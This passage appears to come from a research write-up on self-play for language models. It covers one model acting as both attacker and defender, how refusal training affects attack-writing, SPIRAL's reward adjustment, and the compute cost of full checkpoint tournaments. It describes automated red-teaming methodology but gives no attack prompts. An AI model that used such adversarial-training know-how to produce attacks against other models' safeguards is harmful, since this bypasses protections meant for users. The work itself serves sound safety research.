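When one model plays both attacker and defender, each checkpoint supplies a row and a column of the matrix, and training in one role can weaken the model in the other. For example, a model that gets better at refusing harmful requests may become less willing to write attacks. The defender's results against the current attacker would then improve even if its defence stayed the same.

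Researchers disagree about whether it is worthwhile for the two roles to share a model. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses one model to set tasks and solve them, because training a separate adversary would need more memory and is often unstable. *Reflections and Fragments* gives each role its own small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen model, so that learning one role cannot directly disrupt the other. *SPADE* (2026) says that an earlier system, R-Zero, worked better with two separate models than with one, but stopped improving after a few rounds.

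SPIRAL trains a shared model by comparing each result with the average for that game and role, so that an advantage such as moving first does not count as skill. Without this adjustment, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. Its win rate against its current copy would have stayed near 50% during this decline.

### The cost of a full matrix

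Language models take a lot of computation to run, which may be one reason full matrices are rare. SPIRAL's training used about 51,200 samples of play and took roughly 25 hours on eight high-end processors for the smaller models. Saving a checkpoint every 16 steps would give 25 checkpoints up to step 384, or 300 pairs. At 200 games per pair, the matrix would require 60,000 games.

A smaller tournament of six checkpoints, 80 steps apart, would be feasible. Its 15 pairs would need 3,000 games, about 6% of the number of training samples. The results could show forgetting over the run and the true length of cycles longer than 160 steps.

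When an attacker sends only one message per conversation, the experimenter can also save work by generating each attacker's messages once and reusing them against every defender. With ten attacker and ten defender checkpoints and 500 messages per attacker, this takes 5,000 attacker messages instead of 50,000, but the defenders still have to write 50,000 answers and the judge has to assess them all. In longer conversations, the attacker's next message depends on the defender's reply, so each pair has to play separately.
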